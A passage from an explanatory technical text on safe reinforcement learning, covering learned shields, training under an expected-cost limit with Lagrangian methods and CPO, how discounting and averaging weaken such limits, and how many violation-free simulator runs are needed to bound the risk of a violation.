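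During training, a shield learned from accidents can be relied on only to make those accidents less likely to recur. After training, it may work well against familiar dangers, but its past performance can't be used to set an upper limit on the risk from unfamiliar ones.

### Training with a limit on expected cost

Constrained training puts the safety requirement into the learning objective instead of checking each action. The designer assigns a cost to each violation, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost is at most a limit C:

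E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ C,

where cₜ is the cost at step t. Lagrangian methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

These methods need no model of the environment, and the designer does not have to list the actions. But a limit on expected cost can allow more than it appears to. If costs add up within a run, a limit of one violation per 100 runs on average allows one run in every 10,000 to have 100 violations. Discounting also makes later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts for 0.13, so a cost limit of 0.01 would permit a 7.5% chance of one at that step. If the designer gives each violation a cost of 1, does not discount it, and ends the run at the first violation, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation.

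Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods cannot guarantee safety at any given time during training. The agent must incur costs before λ can adjust. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) aims to control the policy's cost at every update, but it relies on approximations and cost estimates, and Hashimoto and colleagues point out that its constraint applies to expected costs rather than individual actions. Both kinds of method also earned much lower rewards in the earlier comparison with a risk budget. If learning succeeds and the environment stays the same, they can produce a policy whose average cost after training is close to the limit.

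This weaker guarantee is acceptable when violations are minor and reversible, such as a delivery that arrives a few minutes late or a battery that runs slightly warm. It can also be acceptable when all training happens in a simulator, because accidents there do no harm and the designer can test the finished policy before using it.

More serious violations call for more testing. About 3,000 runs without a violation are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of one is below 0.1% per run. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. Either result applies only to the conditions that the simulator reproduces.
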